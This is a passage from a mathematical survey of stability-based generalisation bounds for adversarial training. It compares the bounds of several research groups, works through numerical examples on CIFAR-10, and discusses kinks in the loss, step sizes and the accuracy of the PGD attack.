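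In the logistic example, the parameter gradient of the ordinary loss is yxℓ′(yθx). At θ = 0 this equals −yx/2, which changes by 1/2 for each unit change in x, so L_z = 1/2 near zero. The lemma therefore bounds the jump by 2 × 1/2 × ε = ε, which is exactly the jump calculated above. The bound is tight here because the worst-case input moves from one end of the allowed range to the other.

In the lemma, the kink size η grows in proportion to the perturbation radius ε. With the same L_z, η is four times as large at ε = 8/255 as at 2/255, which fits the finding that robust overfitting is much worse at the larger radius. At ε = 0, the lemma reduces to ordinary smoothness.

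η can be large even when ε is small. In an L∞ attack, L_z measures the effect of changing all the pixel values at once. For a CIFAR-10 image, a change of 8/255 in each of the 3,072 values has a Euclidean length of about 1.7, some 55 times the nominal radius. If no gradient is longer than L, two gradients can differ by at most 2L, so the lemma's fixed term is informative only when L_zε is less than L.

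The lemma also doesn't prove that kinks exist. Liu and colleagues treated the fixed term as a sign of non-smoothness, but Kanai and colleagues object that this ignores how the worst-case input depends on the parameters. If that input moves by at most C times the change in θ, the third step of the proof gives L_zC‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ instead of 2L_zε, and the adversarial loss is smooth with constant β + CL_z. For a linear classifier under an L2 attack, C is ε divided by the smallest length θ can have. Showing that a kink exists requires finding an actual jump in the gradient, as in the logistic example.

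### When the kinks disappear

The worst-case input moves gradually as the parameters change if the loss is strongly concave in the input. Strong concavity means that the loss curves downward in every direction by at least some amount μ > 0, like a dome, so it has only one highest point in the allowed range. If the loss is twice differentiable and the attack uses the L2 norm, moving the parameters by a distance d changes the slope of the dome by at most L_z·d. Since the slope changes by at least μ per unit of distance in the input, the highest point moves by at most L_z·d/μ. The adversarial loss is therefore smooth with constant β + L_z²/μ.

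Ordinary losses seldom have this shape. In the linear examples above, the loss is convex in the input, the opposite of what the argument needs. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, create the dome by replacing the fixed limit ε with a penalty on large perturbations. Their attacker maximises

g(θ; x′, y) − (k/2)‖x′ − x‖²

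If the gradient of g with respect to the input changes by at most K per unit of distance, any k greater than K makes this expression strongly concave with μ = k − K. In the logistic example, the worst perturbation near θ = 0 is about −yθ/(2k). It passes continuously through zero as θ changes sign, so the kink disappears.

A larger penalty also weakens protection, because it makes the attacker choose smaller perturbations. Sinha and colleagues therefore promise only small to moderate robustness. *Train simultaneously, generalize better* (Farnia and Ozdaglar, 2020) also assumes strong concavity in its stability analysis of minimax problems. Under this assumption, the stability results for ordinary training carry over to adversarial training. Xiao and colleagues object that the assumption fails in practice, and that a bound like the one for ordinary training cannot explain why adversarial training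 generalises so much worse.

Smoothness near a particular θ doesn't require strong concavity everywhere. Kanai and colleagues show that if a worst-case input lies strictly inside the allowed range and the loss curves downward there by at least c in every direction, the adversarial loss is locally smooth with constant β + L_z²/c. This holds as long as the worst-case input stays on the same peak. Some defences flatten the loss around each input to make the model more robust, but flattening reduces c and so raises the constant, which can make the adversarial loss less smooth in the parameters. A network's loss also usually has several peaks in the input, so a small parameter update can make a different peak the highest, which brings the kink back.

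### Kinks that point only downward

Smoothness of the ordinary loss also restricts the shape of the kinks, whatever the attack. A function is weakly convex if adding a large enough multiple of ‖θ‖² makes it convex. The downward curvature of the ordinary loss g never exceeds β, so g + (β/2)‖θ‖² is convex in θ for every input x′. The maximum of convex functions is convex, so h + (β/2)‖θ‖² is convex too, where h is the adversarial loss. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) use this weak convexity to design a more stable training method in *Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond*. If the ordinary loss is itself convex in θ, so is the adversarial loss.

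A weakly convex loss can have V-shaped kinks, as in |θ|, but not upside-down ones, as in −|θ|, which would be much worse for stability. On −|θ|, two models on opposite sides of zero move apart by 2α at every step, whereas on |θ| they overshoot and then turn back. However, V-shaped kinks cannot cancel one another, so averaging the loss over a training set doesn't remove them. In linear regression, each kink from an exact fit involves only one example, so averaging divides its size by n. But the kinks where a coordinate of θ is zero occur at the same place for every example, so they don't shrink as n grows.

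### Where real networks break the assumptions

Most image classifiers use the ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers with zero and has a kink there, so their ordinary loss violates the smoothness assumption even without an attack. The loss need not be weakly convex either, because a negative weight after a ReLU can turn its convex kink into a concave one. Liu and colleagues extend the lemma by allowing the ordinary gradient to jump by a fixed amount when the parameters change and by another when the input changes. Both amounts are added to 2L_zε, so η no longer shrinks to zero with ε. Xiao and colleagues keep the smooth version and justify it with results showing that very wide ReLU networks are close to smooth. Smooth activations such as ELU avoid the problem.

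A smooth activation doesn't guarantee finite constants, though. The lemma requires values of β and L_z that hold at every θ training might reach. For example, suppose a network has two weights in sequence and outputs θ₂θ₁x. Its gradient with respect to θ₁ is proportional to θ₂, so it grows without bound as θ₂ does. The constants are finite only if the parameters stay within a bounded region, and the worst point in that region then determines their values.

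Even in the one-parameter logistic model, a global constant gives a loose bound. L_z is 1/2 near θ = 0 but reaches about 1.1 at yθx ≈ −2.4, where the model is confidently wrong. With L_z ≈ 1.1, the lemma gives η ≈ 2.2ε, more than twice the actual jump at θ = 0. Xiao and colleagues suggest studying L_z locally, as a function of θ, and penalising it during training.

Experiments by Liu and colleagues suggest that worst-case inputs change abruptly in real networks. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, shifted the parameters slightly in opposite directions and compared the perturbations that PGD found for the two shifted networks. The perturbations stayed very similar when the shift was along a random direction, but they became much less alike, and the robust error rose steeply, when it was along the direction in which the loss curves most sharply. The sharpest curvature consistently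 increased with the perturbation radius ε, as did the gradients remaining at the end of training. In ordinary training, these gradients almost vanished.

These measurements can't distinguish a true kink from a very sharp bend, because they compare parameters a finite distance apart. The difference matters little for training if the bend is narrower than a typical update, since two models on opposite sides of it still receive very different gradients from the same image. PGD may also have reached a different local maximum while the true worst-case input hardly moved.

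## Bounding the distance between two training runs

One can bound stability by comparing two hypothetical runs of the same algorithm on neighbouring datasets S and S′, and bounding how far each update can move the two models apart. Adding these bounds over T updates bounds the distance between the final models. Multiplying this bound by L, the bound on the loss gradient, gives a bound on the difference in loss and therefore on the expected robust generalisation gap.

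### Two runs with the same random choices

Let θₜ and θ′ₜ be the parameters of the two runs after t steps, and δₜ = ‖θₜ − θ′ₜ‖ the distance between them. Both runs start from the same parameters, so δ₀ = 0. They also use the examples in the same order and start PGD from the same random points. When the run on S uses its 17th photograph, the run on S′ uses its own 17th photograph. We can pair the runs this way because uniform stability measures the difference between their average losses, which doesn't depend on how we pair the outcomes.

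At each step, the algorithm picks one of the n examples at random. Both runs keep the same parameters until it picks the position where the datasets differ. The probability that this happens within t steps is at most t/n. With 50,000 examples, the probability that the runs still have the same parameters after 1,000 steps is at least 98%.

The algorithm picks the differing position about once every n steps. The two runs then compute gradients on different photographs, which may have nothing in common. Each run moves by at most αL, so the distance between them grows by at most 2αL.

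All other steps use a shared example, and how far apart they can push the runs depends on the shape of the loss. If G(δ) is the largest distance that a shared step can produce from a distance δ, then

E[δₜ₊₁] ≤ (1 − 1/n) · E[G(δₜ)] + (1/n) · (E[δₜ] + 2αL)

The main results differ mostly in what they assume about the loss and hence in what they can prove about G.

### Smooth convex losses

Hardt and colleagues introduced this recursion for ordinary training. If the loss is convex and smooth, a shared step can't increase the distance as long as α is at most 2/β. For example, on the loss βθ²/2 a gradient step multiplies the distance between two models by |1 − αβ|, which is at most 1 for such step sizes.

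In higher dimensions, the proof uses a property of smooth convex functions:

⟨∇h(θ) − ∇h(θ′), θ − θ′⟩ ≥ (1/β) ‖∇h(θ) − ∇h(θ′)‖²

The left side measures how strongly the two gradient steps pull the models together. The inequality guarantees some pull whenever the gradients differ, and this guaranteed minimum grows with the difference. The models can still overshoot, but for α ≤ 2/β the pull is at least as large as the overshoot.

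So G(δ) = δ, and the recursion becomes

E[δₜ₊₁] ≤ E[δₜ] + 2αL/n

Summing over T steps gives an expected distance of at most 2LαT/n, and the gap is at most 2L²αT/n. The algorithm uses the replaced example T/n times on average, and each use separates the models by at most 2Lα, while steps on shared examples do not increase the distance. For one pass through the data, T = n and the bound on the gap is 2L²α, so this bound shrinks as the dataset grows only if the step size shrinks too.

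If the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward by at least γ in every direction, a shared step multiplies the distance between the models by at most 1 − αγ. This shrinking limits how much separation can build up, and Hardt and colleagues obtain a bound of 2L²/(γn) that holds however long training lasts.

These results concern ordinary training, so ε doesn't appear in them. They apply to adversarial training only where the adversarial loss is smooth.

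### Convex losses with kinks

At a kink in the loss, updating both models on the same data can push them apart, even if the loss is convex. *Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent on Nonsmooth Convex Losses* (Bassily, Feldman and colleagues, 2020) works out how far apart they can get, assuming only that the loss is convex and its gradients have norm at most L.

Their proof follows the squared distance. After a shared step,

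δₜ₊₁² = δₜ² − 2α⟨∇h(θₜ) − ∇h(θ′ₜ), θₜ − θ′ₜ⟩ + α²‖∇h(θₜ) − ∇h(θ′ₜ)‖²

Convexity makes the inner product at least zero, so the middle term never increases the distance. Without smoothness, the inner product may be zero even when the two gradients are very different. The last term is at most 4α²L², since two gradients of length at most L can differ by at most 2L. A shared step therefore adds at most 4α²L² to the squared distance.

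In the worst case, each step moves the two models apart at right angles to their current separation, so by Pythagoras' theorem the squares of the moves add up. T such moves of length 2αL give a distance of 2αL√T, far less than the 2αLT they would give in a straight line. On the function |θ|, this growth can't continue, because two models that a kink has pushed apart move back toward each other at the next step. With many parameters it can continue, because each step may meet a new kink in a new direction.

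Including the steps on the replaced example, the proof gives

E[δ_T] ≤ 2Lα√T + 4LαT/n

The published theorem rounds this up to 4L(α√T + αT/n). The distance also can't exceed 2R if training keeps the parameters in a ball of radius R. For a constant step size, the theorem's bound also holds, up to a constant factor, with very high probability over the random choice of examples. If the algorithm instead cycles through the examples in a fixed order, such a bound holds whatever the order.

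Xing and colleagues applied this result to adversarial training. The result requires only convexity and the constant L, both of which the adversarial loss inherits from the ordinary loss. The distance is therefore of order Lα√T + LαT/n, again capped by the size of the parameter region. They compare this with the order LαT/n for ordinary training on a smooth loss and, using a lower bound as further support, conclude that adversarial training is less stable.

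Because of the extra term, the bound doesn't shrink as n grows if a single pass uses the common step size of order 1/√n, which makes α√T of order 1. Bassily and colleagues recover a bound of order 1/√n by taking α = 1/n^(3/2) and T = n², up to constants. On CIFAR-10, this means a step size of about 0.00000009 and 2.5 billion steps on single images, or 50,000 passes through the dataset. They also show that no other schedule of step sizes gets the optimal rate from this bound in substantially fewer steps. Xing and colleagues consider such training impractical.

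The perturbation radius ε doesn't appear in the bound either. Xiao and colleagues object that the bound is the same for ε near zero, where adversarial training is almost ordinary training, and for ε = 16/255, where it generalises very poorly. At ε = 0 the loss is smooth and the result of Hardt and colleagues applies, but the bound still contains the term Lα√T.

### Limiting the size of the kinks

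Xiao and colleagues brought ε into the bound through approximate smoothness, with η = 2L_zε for the adversarial loss. They proved that if the loss is also convex and α is at most 1/β, a shared step satisfies

G(δ) = δ + αη

The proof has two cases. If the gradients of the two models differ by at most η, the triangle inequality shows that one step adds at most αη to the distance. If they differ by more than η, ordinary curvature has to account only for the excess, so a weaker form of the inequality for smooth functions applies, with ‖∇h(θ) − ∇h(θ′)‖ − η replacing the full difference on the right. This inequality guarantees that the step draws the models together enough to cancel any increase in distance beyond αη.

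We can check the formula on the function |θ|. Its slope jumps by 2 at θ = 0, so η = 2 and β can be as small as we like. If two models start 0.002 apart on opposite sides of 0 and each take a step of size 0.1, the formula bounds the distance between them by 0.002 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.202, and the actual distance is 0.198.

The recursion for the expected distance is now

E[δₜ₊₁] ≤ E[δₜ] + α(η + 2L/n)

and after T steps the gap is at most L(η + 2L/n)αT. With step sizes that vary, their sum replaces αT. Setting ε = 0 makes η zero and returns the bound of Hardt and colleagues.

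Strong convexity again stops the bound from growing with T. Xiao and colleagues obtain Lη/γ + 2L²/(γn), whose first term doesn't depend on n, so more training data can't bring the bound below Lη/γ.

### A numerical example

If L = L_z = 1, ε = 8/255, n = T = 50,000 and α = 0.01, then η = 2 × 8/255 ≈ 0.063 and αT = 500.

| Result | Assumptions besides gradients of length at most L | Bound on the gap | Does ε appear? | Value |
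|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardt and colleagues | convex, smooth | 2L²αT/n | no, ordinary training | 0.02 |
| Bassily and colleagues, applied by Xing and colleagues | convex | 2L²α√T + 4L²αT/n | no | 4.5 |
| Xiao and colleagues | convex, approximately smooth | L(η + 2L/n)αT | yes, through η | 31.4 |

The value in the middle row uses the constants from the proof. The rounded constants of the theorem give 9.0.

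A classifier that gives each of ten classes a probability of 1/10 has a cross-entropy loss of ln 10, or about 2.3, on every image. If a network fits its training set perfectly but only matches that loss on new images, its gap is about 2.3. The gap can be larger, because a confident mistake has a higher loss than a uniform guess, but a bound of 31 does not exclude any outcome that a practitioner would worry about. The bound reaches 2.3 after only about 3,700 steps, while the bound for smooth losses takes almost 5.8 million.

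Almost all of the 31.4 comes from steps on shared examples. Each of these steps can separate the models by only αη, about 0.0006, but there are almost 50,000 of them, so their contributions sum to 31.4. A step on the replaced example can separate the models by 0.02, but it occurs only about once in 50,000 steps, so the 1/n term contributes 0.02. The two contributions would be equal at a radius of L/(L_zn), which is 0.005/255 here and far smaller than any radius in use.

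The example is fairly close to real training. Real training averages the gradient over a batch of images, so more steps include the replaced example, but averaging dilutes its effect by the same factor and the formula stays the same. With batches of 128 images, 50,000 steps are 128 passes through CIFAR-10, a typical length for adversarial training.

The constants are more doubtful. For a logistic classifier that is linear in the 3,072 colour values of an image, an L∞ attack gives L_z ≈ 28 at θ = 0, because it changes all the values at once. Realistic constants for a deep network would probably make the bound much larger than 31.

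### Where the looseness comes from

The recursion of Xiao and colleagues adds αη at every shared step, including those before the first use of the replaced example, when the two runs are still identical. In a single pass of 50,000 random draws, the runs differ for only about 37% of the steps on average. Adding αη only at these steps would lower the kink term from 31.4 to 11.5. The reduction almost vanishes over many passes, because the replaced example then appears early in the run, and it is less than 1% for the 128 passes with batches.

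The recursion also assumes that the models meet a kink of the largest possible size at every shared step and that all the jumps push them apart in the same direction. Between kinks, a smooth convex loss doesn't push the models apart. If the two models were on opposite sides of a full-sized kink in only 7% of the steps, the kink term would fall to about 2.2. In general, the fraction isn't guaranteed to be this low, because the attack's worst-case input can jump at different parameters for each image.

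If we knew only that each run moves by at most αL per step, our bound on the distance between the two models would be 2LαT = 1,000. Approximate smoothness lowers this bound by a factor of about 32.

### What a loose bound can still show

In the formula, the attack can cause instability through kinks in the loss on all the other examples, which can amplify a small initial difference between the two runs even if the attack doesn't make the replaced example more influential. Possible remedies are reducing L_z, smoothing the kinks, or taking fewer and smaller steps. These remedies would not follow from a bound that treated adversarial training as a generic learning problem.

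The formula also shows how the guarantee changes with each setting, whatever the exact constants. With L_z fixed, the kink term is proportional to ε, so in the example it falls to 7.8 at a radius of 2/255. At a constant step size, the kink term is also proportional to the number of steps. Increasing n alone from 50,000 to 500,000 reduces the total by only 0.018.

These results describe the upper bound, and the gap itself may behave differently. The gap could stay constant while the bound grows with ε, so only lower bounds or experiments can show that the gap grows too. The bound's weak dependence on n calls for particular caution, because extra images do improve robust generalisation in practice. If the loss is well behaved and the parameters stay bounded, the gap for a model with a fixed number of parameters must tend to zero as n grows. The bound does not show this improvement because of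 its kink term.

Xiao and colleagues use the formula mainly to interpret robust overfitting. They add its bound on the gap to a standard bound on how far the training loss remains from its minimum, D²/(αT) + L²α, where D is the distance from the initial parameters to the best ones. As training continues, D²/(αT) falls and the bound on the gap rises, so the total falls and then rises, like the robust test error in adversarial training. Ordinary training has the same two opposing terms, but in the example the rising one grows about 1,600 times more slowly. The comparison is suggestive, but a U-shaped upper bound doesn't prove that the test error has the same shape.

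### When the loss is not convex

The loss of a neural network isn't convex in its parameters, so a shared step can separate two models even where the loss is smooth. Where the loss curves downward, the model further down the slope may move away faster. In general,

G(δ) = (1 + αβ)δ + αη

Every step can now multiply the existing distance. With β = 1 and a constant step size of 0.01, the factor after 50,000 steps is 1.01^50,000, or about 10²¹⁶. The resulting bound is useless, since the models can't be more than 1,000 apart.

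Hardt and colleagues limit this exponential growth in two ways. First, they let the step size decay at least as fast as c/t, where t is the step number. The growth factor from step t₀ to step T is then about (T/t₀)^(βc), a power of T instead of an exponential. Second, they use the fact that the two runs coincide until the algorithm first uses the replaced example. If that happens after step t₀, the steps have already become small when the runs start to differ.

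The proof chooses t₀ and treats two possibilities separately. With probability at most t₀/n, the algorithm has already used the replaced example. The proof then makes no attempt to follow the models and simply charges B, the largest possible loss. Otherwise the distance at t₀ is zero, and solving the recursion from there to T bounds the final distance. With q = βc, the gap is at most about

B·t₀/n + ((2L² + nηL)/(βn)) · (T/t₀)^q

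A larger t₀ raises the first term and lowers the second. For their main theorem, Xiao and colleagues simply take t₀ = 1, with c = 1/β, which is safe but very wasteful. Wang and colleagues call the published result conservative and restate it with the best choice of t₀:

gap ≤ ((1 + 1/q)/n) · (2cL² + ncηL)^(1/(1+q)) · (BT)^(q/(1+q))

The result holds if the loss lies between 0 and B, αₜ = c/t, and c is at most 1/β. With η = 0, it reduces to the earlier result of Hardt and colleagues for ordinary training, apart from small differences in the constants.

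The bound depends heavily on t₀. With the previous values of L, η, n and T, and with β = c = 1 and B = 2.3, setting t₀ = 1 gives a bound of about 3,100. The best t₀ is about 8,300, a sixth of the way through the first pass, and gives 0.76. Without an attack, the same formula gives 0.02. The adversarial bound exceeds B, and so becomes useless, after about nine passes through the data, compared with more than 14,000 passes for ordinary training.

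The bound of 0.76 for non-convex losses is lower than the bound of 31 for convex ones almost entirely because it was computed with smaller steps. With αₜ = 1/t, the step sizes sum to 11.4 over 50,000 steps, compared with 500 in the earlier example. The convex formula gives 0.72 for the same step sizes. The step size falls to 0.00002 by the end of the first pass, whereas standard recipes for adversarial training keep it thousands of times larger for a hundred passes.

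Xiao and colleagues write that convexity makes no major difference to their analysis. That is a fair description of how ε and T enter the two formulas, but only when the step sizes decay. With a constant step size, this proof gives no useful bound for a general non-convex loss.

### Wide two-layer networks

One way to allow constant steps is to study a network whose loss is almost convex. Zhang, Wang and Arora (2024) did this in *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Training for Shallow Neural Networks*. Their network has one layer of m hidden units and sorts inputs into two classes:

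f(x; W) = Σₛ aₛ φ(⟨wₛ, x⟩)

Each hidden unit s has a weight vector wₛ, which training adjusts, and an output weight aₛ of size 1/√m, which stays fixed. The activation φ must be smooth, and its slope must be at most 1 and change at a rate of at most H. This excludes ReLU but allows smoothed versions of it. The loss is logistic, and all inputs, including the perturbed ones, have Euclidean length at most C_x. The theorem holds for any data distribution and any starting weights.

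The network's curvature comes from its activations, and each hidden unit's contribution to the output is scaled by 1/√m. Zhang and colleagues show that the adversarial loss becomes convex after adding (l/2)‖W‖² with l = HC_x²/√m. Its downward curvature is therefore at most l, which shrinks as the width m grows. This bound still holds at the kinks created by the attack, because they only point downward, like the bottom of a V.

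They can then reuse the squared-distance argument of Bassily and colleagues. Convexity ensured that the inner product of the gradient difference and the parameter difference was never negative. In the wide network it can be negative, but only by l times the squared distance. Each step may therefore enlarge the squared distance by a factor slightly above 1. For training with the full dataset at every step and an exact attack, the result is

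‖W_T − W′_T‖² ≤ exp(1 + 2HC_x²αT/√m) · 4C_x²α²(T + 1) · (1 + (T + 1)/n²)

The exponential is harmless if the width satisfies

m ≥ H²C_x⁴α²(T + 1)²

because the exponent is then at most 3. The distance is of order C_x(α√T + αT/n), which matches the result of Xing and colleagues for convex losses, now for an actual neural network and with constant steps.

The width condition is severe. With H = C_x = 1, α = 0.01 and T = 50,000, the network needs about 250,000 hidden units. For CIFAR-10 images with colour values between 0 and 1, C_x can be as large as 55, which raises the requirement to more than two trillion. Zhang and colleagues point out that we can also read the condition as a limit on training time, with T at most about √m/(αHC_x²). With H = C_x = 1, a network with 1,000 hidden units could take about 3,200 steps of size 0.01.

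Even when the condition holds, the bound is loose. In the example with 250,000 units, the distance is at most about 20. The loss can change by at most C_x per unit of distance, so the bound on the gap is also about 20, compared with a chance-level loss of 0.69 for two classes. An infinitely wide network would lower this bound only to 7.4.

Zhang and colleagues get more from the theorem by choosing smaller steps. The gradient of the logistic loss is never larger than a constant times the loss itself, so a model with low adversarial loss is also less sensitive to changes in its parameters. This gives a bound on the ratio of test to training loss:

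E[test loss] ≤ E[training loss] / (1 − C_xδ)

where both losses are adversarial and δ, the worst-case distance between the two models, must be below 1/C_x. If C_xδ is 0.1, the expected test loss is at most 11% above the expected training loss.

For a step size of order 1/(C_x²√T), a width of at least order T and no more than order n² steps, they prove that some iterate has an expected adversarial test loss of at most

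1.1 · (adversarial loss of W) + O(C_x²‖W − W₀‖²/√T) + O(1/√T)

Here W₀ holds the starting weights, and W can be any other setting of the weights. If a robust network exists near the starting point, training will therefore find one that is almost as good, which makes a good starting point, such as a pre-trained model, valuable. But the guarantee applies to the best iterate, which may not be the last. Running for the full n² steps on a dataset the size of CIFAR-10 would also require billions of hidden units.

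The bound holds for perturbations of any size, as long as the perturbed inputs remain within the ball of radius C_x. For a given C_x, the guarantee therefore doesn't change with ε, a limitation it shares with the result of Xing and colleagues. The theorem shows that constant-step adversarial training of a non-convex network can be stable, but it doesn't explain why a larger ε makes generalisation worse.

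### Training spread over many machines

The recursion also extends to training in which no single machine holds all the data. *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training* (Hosseini, Cao and Sayed, 2025) considers K machines, called agents, with N examples each. Every agent keeps its own copy of the model and shares its parameters, but not its data, with its neighbours. At each step, it perturbs one of its examples, takes a gradient step on the perturbed example and then replaces its parameters with a weighted average of its own and its neighbours'.

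For convex losses and step sizes of at most 1/β, the gap for each agent's model is at most

2L(L_zε + L/(KN)) · Σαₜ

This is the bound of Xiao and colleagues with n = KN. The gap here is between an agent's expected loss on new data and its average loss on all agents' training examples. The local gradient steps obey the same limits as before, and averaging can't increase an existing separation because the weights sum to 1. A replaced example directly affects only the agent that holds it. Its influence then spreads through the network, but averaging over the K possible locations of the replacement gives the factor 1/(KN). Hosseini and colleagues use an on-average form of stability for this last step, although they still bound every gradient by its worst case.

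In the earlier example, ten agents with 5,000 images each have the same bound of 31.4 as one machine with 50,000. If each agent had 50,000 images, the term in 1/(KN) would fall from 0.02 to 0.002 and the total would hardly change. Hosseini and colleagues argue that collaboration permits longer training without overfitting. In their bound this is true only when ε or the dataset is very small, because adding agents doesn't reduce the term containing ε.

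The proof also assumes that each example has a unique worst-case perturbation, so that the adversarial loss is differentiable. Logistic regression under an L2 attack satisfies this everywhere except at θ = 0.

To test the predictions, Hosseini and colleagues simulated logistic regression with ten agents, ten examples per agent and 200 input features. They flipped 10% of the labels so that no linear classifier could separate the classes reliably, used a step size of 0.03 and repeated each experiment 15 times. The robust generalisation gap grew with both ε and the number of steps, which is consistent with the bound.

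They also compared four networks: fully connected, ring, star-like and isolated agents. The fully connected agents had smaller gaps than the isolated ones. The bound is the same for all four because averaging over the location of the replaced example removes the communication pattern from the formula. Hosseini and colleagues leave it to future work to include the pattern and to extend the analysis to non-convex losses.

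## Accounting for the attack used during training

Most of the bounds so far assume that every update uses the true worst-case input. In practice, PGD takes about ten steps and returns an input that raises the loss but probably does not maximize it. Researchers measure this attack error either as the distance between the returned input and the worst-case input or as the difference between their losses.

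### Attack error in the existing bounds

Xing and colleagues measure the attack's error by Δ, the largest distance between the input that the attack finds and the nearest worst-case input. The parameter gradient is then off by at most L_zΔ in each run, so every step can push the two runs apart by an extra 2αL_zΔ. Over T steps, this adds a term of order L_zΔαT to their bound for convex losses. In the earlier example, where L = L_z = 1 and αT = 500, Δ = 1/255 adds about 3.9 to a bound of 4.5.

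When the attack finds true worst-case inputs, both training runs follow subgradients of the same convex function, so their steps can move the two models apart only by overshooting. The gradient at an approximate worst case need not be a subgradient of that function, so convexity no longer guarantees this limit, and the errors from the attack add up.

Zhang and colleagues, in their analysis of wide two-layer networks, use the loss. Let ρ be the most by which the loss at the input found can fall short of the true maximum. If the loss is convex in the parameters and v and v′ are the gradients that the two runs use on a shared example, then

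⟨v − v′, θ − θ′⟩ ≥ −2ρ

For a perfect attack, the right side is zero. Otherwise, a shared step can add 4αρ to the squared distance, and T steps can add 2√(ραT) to the distance. Wide networks are nearly convex, and the bound of Zhang and colleagues contains the same term up to a constant. In the example, a shortfall of 0.01 adds 4.5, which doubles the bound. To keep this term below the term from the kinks, the attack must come within about αL² of the maximum, so smaller training steps require a more accurate attack.

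When Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD many times around the same image, it ended at many different points with very similar losses. For such an attack, Δ may be large while ρ is small, so ρ, which is based on the loss, is the better measure for PGD.

Xiao and colleagues also use the distance, replacing ε with ε + Δ in their bound. Since Δ can't exceed 2ε, even the weakest attack at most triples the kink term, from 31.4 to 94 in the example. They remark that models trained with weak attacks generalise worse in practice, and that their bound has the same order for all attacks.

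The extra Δ is unnecessary. Tian and Mao (2025) point out in *Algorithmic Stability Based Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Training* that any two perturbed versions of an image lie within 2ε of each other, whichever attack produced them. On an example that both runs share, the attack can therefore make their gradients differ by at most 2L_zε. If the ordinary loss is convex and smooth in the parameters, the rest of the step can't move the models further apart. The original bound of 31.4 therefore holds for a perfect attack, a poor one or none at all, so it is no reason to prefer an accurate attack.

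The experimental evidence is mixed too. Xing and colleagues simulated linear regression with 1,000 examples and added random errors to the exact attack. At ε = 0.2, the average gap over 100 repetitions rose from 0.085 to 0.088, but it varied by about 0.18 between repetitions, so the rise could easily be due to chance. The adversarial test loss rose more clearly, at least at ε = 0.4. On CIFAR-10, they found larger gaps with a one-step attack than with five-step PGD at similar training accuracy. However, they tested each network against its own training attack, so the two gaps don't measure the same thing.

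Cheng, Fu and Farnia (2024), in *Stability and Generalization in Free Adversarial Training*, tested all their networks against PGD and found the opposite. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the gap between robust training and test accuracy was 42.5 points after training with a one-step attack and 51.4 points with a ten-step attack. The ten-step attack raised robust test accuracy from 38.9% to 43.7%, but it raised robust training accuracy more, which widened the gap.

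### Separate attacks for training and evaluation

Tian and Mao therefore treat the attack used in training and the attack used for evaluation as two separate functions, π and J. Each takes an image, its label and the model's parameters, and returns an image in which no colour value has moved by more than ε. The loss under evaluation is

g_J(θ; x, y) = g(θ; J(x, y, θ), y)

This loss equals the adversarial loss if J finds the true worst case, and the ordinary loss if J leaves the image unchanged. The same theorem can therefore cover a network that is trained against one attack and evaluated against another.

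Both attacks react to the model. If the parameters change slightly, the perturbed image may hardly move or may jump to the other side of the allowed range. Tian and Mao call this sensitivity expansiveness and define it, for a threshold c, as

q_c(J) = sup ‖J(x, y, θ) − J(x, y, θ′)‖ / ‖θ − θ′‖, over all x, y and all θ, θ′ with ‖θ − θ′‖ > c

All distances here are Euclidean. With c = 0, a single jump in the worst-case input makes the expansiveness infinite. In the one-parameter logistic example, this input jumps by 2ε as θ changes sign. At ε = 8/255, the ratio of input distance to model distance is 63 for two models 0.001 apart on opposite sides of zero, and it grows as the models get closer. A positive c keeps the ratio finite by excluding pairs of models closer than c. Two perturbed versions of a CIFAR-10 image are at most 2ε√d ≈ 3.5 apart, where d = 3,072 is the number of colour values,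 so q_c can't exceed 3.5/c.

The proof follows two runs, as before, and splits each step on a shared example into two parts. Changing the parameters while holding the perturbed image fixed changes the gradient by at most βδ, where δ is the distance between the models. The perturbed image then moves by at most q_c(π)δ, which changes the gradient by at most L_zq_c(π)δ. The distance after the step is therefore at most

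(1 + αβ + αL_zq_c(π)) · δ

Xiao and colleagues add a fixed amount to the distance at each step, whereas this formula multiplies the distance that already exists. For step sizes up to 1/β, including the steps on the replaced example gives the theorem:

E[δ_T] ≤ (2L/(βn)) · Σ (2 + L_zq_c(π)/β)ᵗ, summed over t from 0 to T

For a convex loss, the 2 in the brackets becomes 1. If the loss curves upward strongly enough compared with L_zq_c(π), the term in brackets falls below 1 and the bound stops growing with T.

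The evaluation attack enters when Tian and Mao convert distance into loss. Let L_x be the most that the ordinary loss can change per unit of distance in the input. For any second threshold c*,

gap ≤ (L + L_xq_c*(J)) · D + 2ε√d · L_x · Q

where D is the bound on the distance and Q is the probability that the final models are less than c* apart. If J has bounded expansiveness even at c* = 0, then Q = 0 and the whole bound falls as 1/n, unlike that of Xiao and colleagues.

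### Why the sign function is a problem

If a coordinate of the input gradient changes from 0.000001 to −0.000001, PGD moves that colour value by a full step in the opposite direction. An arbitrarily small change to the model can cause this, so sign-based PGD has no finite expansiveness at c = 0.

Tian and Mao compare the sign with tanh(γx), a smooth function that also runs from −1 to 1 and gets closer to the sign as γ grows. Its slope never exceeds γ. If the input gradient changes by at most 1 per unit of change in the parameters or the input, their lemma bounds the expansiveness of K attack steps of size s by

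(1 + sγ)ᴷ − 1

For ten steps of 2/255, this is about 0.08 at γ = 1, 1.1 at γ = 10 and 330 at γ = 100. At γ = 1,000 it is about 3 billion, so the limit of 3.5/c is usually more useful.

### Many examples, few steps

The sum in the theorem grows exponentially with T, so the 1/n rate is less of an advance over the earlier bounds than it appears. With L = β = 1, n = 50,000 and no expansiveness, the bound on the distance is about 0.08 after 10 steps and 84 after 20. These numbers assume a step size of 1, so each run moves by at most 1 per step and the models can't be more than 40 apart after 20 steps. Ten times as much data would allow only about three more steps before the bound reached the same value, while one pass through the original data takes 50,000 steps.

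Some of this growth comes from replacing α with its largest allowed value, 1/β. If we keep α = 0.01, each step multiplies the distance by 1.01 instead of 2. The bound is then about 0.8 after 1,000 steps but more than 17,000 after 2,000, even though the models can be at most 40 apart by that point.

For sign-based training, the threshold c loosens the bound further. Tian and Mao set c to the smallest non-zero distance that ever occurs between the two runs, which they concede may be overly pessimistic. In the example, the first separation is at most 2αL = 0.02, so c is also at most 0.02 and the limit 3.5/c is at least 174. With L_z = 1, a shared step could then multiply the distance by 2.7 even for a convex loss. The theorem also allows c to shrink as n grows, which would undo the 1/n rate.

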